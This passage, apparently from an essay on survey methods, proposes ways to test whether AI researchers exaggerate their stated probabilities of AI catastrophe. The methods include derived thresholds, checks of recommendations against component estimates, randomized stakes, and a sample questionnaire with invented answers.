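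Asking people directly for their thresholds may not work well, since few have thought about them. *Derived Thresholds* (Eisenberg and Hershey, 1983) instead inferred physicians' thresholds from their choices. If a doctor leaves patients untreated when the probability of disease is 5% or 8%, but treats them when it is 12% or 20%, her threshold must be between 8% and 12%.

An AI researcher has only one world to judge, but a survey can vary the measure instead of the patient. Imagine a respondent who states a 10% risk and gives these answers:

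| Measure | Lowest probability at which she would support it | Does she support it now? |
|---|---|---|
| More safety research | 0.1% | Yes |
| Mandatory safety testing | 1% | Yes |
| A legal limit on the pace of development | 4% | No |
| A five-year pause | 8% | No |

If she applies her own thresholds, she must believe the risk is between 1% and 4%. If she had believed the 10% she stated, she would have supported all four measures. Her stated odds are 1 to 9, so her k is between 2.7 and 11. One probability and one recommendation could not have given both a lower and an upper limit.

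She might notice the conflict and change a threshold to remove it. Researchers could make that less likely by asking about thresholds some weeks before or after asking for her probability. She might also inflate every probability she mentions, saying "10%" whenever she means 2%. Her thresholds would then be inflated too, and she would look honest. Physical comparisons should help, such as asking whether she would support the pause if the risk were as high as the chance of drawing the only red ball from a bag of 25.

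Some people have no threshold to report. A libertarian might oppose a ban on AI research whatever the risk. Taleb and colleagues demand "evidence of no harm" on questions of survival and systemic risk, which amounts to a threshold close to zero. The survey should let respondents say that no probability would change their minds, because a made-up threshold would produce a meaningless estimate of k.

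### Checking a recommendation against its parts

Researchers can also ask for the loss, the cost and the effectiveness separately, and then check whether they add up to the respondent's recommendation. Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) did something similar with more than 200 experts on discounting in *Discounting Disentangled*. A social discount rate determines how much less a government should value a benefit for each year it has to wait. According to a textbook formula, the Ramsey rule,

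discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the rate at which we should care less about people simply because they live later, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η describes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Drupp and colleagues asked experts for each of these and for the discount rate they would recommend.

The median answers were 0.5% for δ, 1 for η and 1.6% for g. With these values, the formula gives a discount rate of 2.1%, close to the median recommendation of 2%. But most of the experts recommended a rate that didn't follow from their own components, which a comparison of the medians alone would not show.

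There is little reason to suspect these economists of inflating their growth forecasts out of fear. Many may have thought the formula left something out, such as uncertainty about growth. Their answers give a rough idea of how often sincere experts depart from a simple rule, so we should be slow to accuse an AI researcher of exaggerating just because the action she recommends doesn't follow from her probability by a simple formula.

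For AI risk, a measure is worth at most p × L × f. Suppose a respondent states a 10% risk (p), considers a catastrophe as bad as losing $1,000 trillion (L), and thinks a safety programme would remove a hundredth of the risk (f). The programme is then worth up to $1 trillion. If she wouldn't pay more than $200 billion for it, she is acting as if the risk were 2%, which would make her k about 5.4.

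But errors in the components compound. If her answers about the loss, the effectiveness and the highest acceptable price are each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the estimate of k is typically wrong by a factor of 3.3, so her k could easily be anywhere from 1.6 to 18. Averaging over 100 such people would reduce the typical error to about 13%, but only if people overestimate each component as often as they underestimate it. They probably don't, because advocates of a programme may overrate its effectiveness and hardly anyone can grasp how much $1,000 trillion is.

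More than three-quarters of Drupp and colleagues' experts found a discount rate of 2% acceptable, despite disagreeing about its components. An AI survey could likewise ask each respondent what range of budgets or policies they would accept. That wouldn't help to identify k, but policymakers might find that people with very different probabilities would accept the same policy.

### Changing the stakes at random

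To test whether stakes affect stated probabilities, researchers could describe the same event to all respondents and randomly vary how bad it would be, as psychologists have done with poisonous apples and falling debris. Respondents wouldn't have to name a threshold or put a value on catastrophe.

It is hard to find an AI-related event whose severity can vary without changing its likelihood. One possibility is that an AI system controlling a region's power grid wrongly cuts off the electricity next year. Everyone would read the same record of the system's past errors and the same description of the operators' checks. One group would learn that backup power takes over within seconds, and the other that the backup is out of order and a blackout would kill thousands. Without the shared description of the checks, people might reasonably assume that operators take more care when lives are at stake,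 and so lower their estimates.

If respondents keep stakes out of their probabilities, both groups should give the same average probability, but the second should recommend more precautions. If stakes affect their probabilities, the second group should also give a higher average probability. Comparing the groups' average log odds shows the factor by which severity has multiplied k.

The experiment would need a lot of people to detect a small effect. Suppose that stated odds typically differ between respondents by a factor of about seven (a standard deviation of 2 in the natural logarithm). For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the groups would have to be about this large:

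| Factor by which severity multiplies the stated odds | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24 |
| 1.5 | 380 |
| 1.2 | 1,900 |

AI Impacts gave two of its 2023 extinction questions to about 660 researchers each. Groups of that size would detect exaggeration by a factor of 1.5, but not 1.2. A smaller experiment could rule out the fivefold exaggeration used in many of the examples above.

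The same method can test other reasons for exaggerating. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that giving a high probability of doom has become a way to signal commitment to the cause among people who work on AI safety. If so, people should give higher numbers when they know their colleagues will see their answers. Researchers could promise anonymity to a random half of respondents and tell the other half, truthfully, that their answers will be published with their names.

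Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score gives forecasters a reason to choose the high end of their range, because a forecast of 0% for an event that then happens incurs an infinite penalty. But choosing the high end is a mistake for a forecaster who only wants the best expected score. If she thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%, her best forecast is the average, 5.05%, and she would expect a worse score if she said 10%. A forecast that looks exaggerated may therefore be the correct average over her uncertainty. Still, a forecaster could be unusually afraid of a disastrous score. An experiment could test for this by paying one group according to the logarithmic score and another according to the Brier score, whose penalty is never infinite. The forecasts would have to be about an event that will either happen or fail to happen soon, such as the blackout.

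Nobody can describe a harmless version of human extinction, so these experiments would have to use lesser events. Even if severity had no effect on estimates of how likely a blackout is, people might still exaggerate the risk of extinction. Experts also have their own opinions about how bad an AI accident would be, and may not believe what the researchers tell them. Because the experiments compare groups, they can't show whether any particular respondent exaggerated.

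### A short questionnaire

The next table combines the first three designs and gives invented answers from two researchers, Ruth and Daniel. The first two questions are the usual pair.

| Question | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100? | 10% | 10% |
| 2. Should society do more AI safety research? | Yes | Yes |
| 3. How likely is the catastrophe if governments adopt no new AI rules? | 16% | 10% |
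| 4. How likely is it if they require independent safety tests from next month? | 6% | 7% |
| 5. How likely are governments to require such tests? | 60% | 10% |
| 6. Should they require them? | Yes | Yes |
| 7. What is the lowest answer to question 3 at which you would support the tests? | 2% | 1% |
| 8. Should governments impose a two-year pause on training larger models? | Yes | No |
| 9. What fraction of the risk in question 3 would the pause remove? | 50% | 40% |
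| 10. How many times worse is the catastrophe than all the costs of the pause, including delayed benefits? | 20 | 50 |
| 11. What is the lowest answer to question 3 at which you would support the pause? | 10% | 5% |
| 12. If you learned that your answer to question 3 was exactly right, would you support the pause? | Yes | Yes |

Ruth and Daniel give the same answers to the usual two questions, but Ruth is more worried about what will happen if nobody acts. Her first answer is as low as 10% only because she thinks governments will probably require safety tests. Daniel doesn't expect them to, so his first and third answers are the same.

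Ruth supports a pause that she would reject if the risk were below 10%. She states a risk of 16%, so her k is at most 1.7. Daniel rejects a pause that he says he would support if the risk were 5%, so he seems to believe the risk is lower than that. He also supports safety tests, for which his threshold is 1%, so his credence seems to be between 1% and 5%, and his k between 2.1 and 11.

Questions 9 and 10 provide a check on the thresholds given in question 11. The break-even probability of the pause should be 1/(20 × 0.5), or 10%, for Ruth and 1/(50 × 0.4), or 5%, for Daniel. Both match the answers to question 11, so Daniel doesn't seem to have misjudged his threshold.

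His last answer is the most revealing. He opposes the pause now but would support it if he knew his number was right, so he can't be opposed to pauses on principle. He may have exaggerated the number, or he may believe it but want better evidence before recommending something so drastic. An interviewer could ask whether he would support the pause if no better evidence would arrive for ten years. If he still said no, exaggeration would be the more likely explanation.
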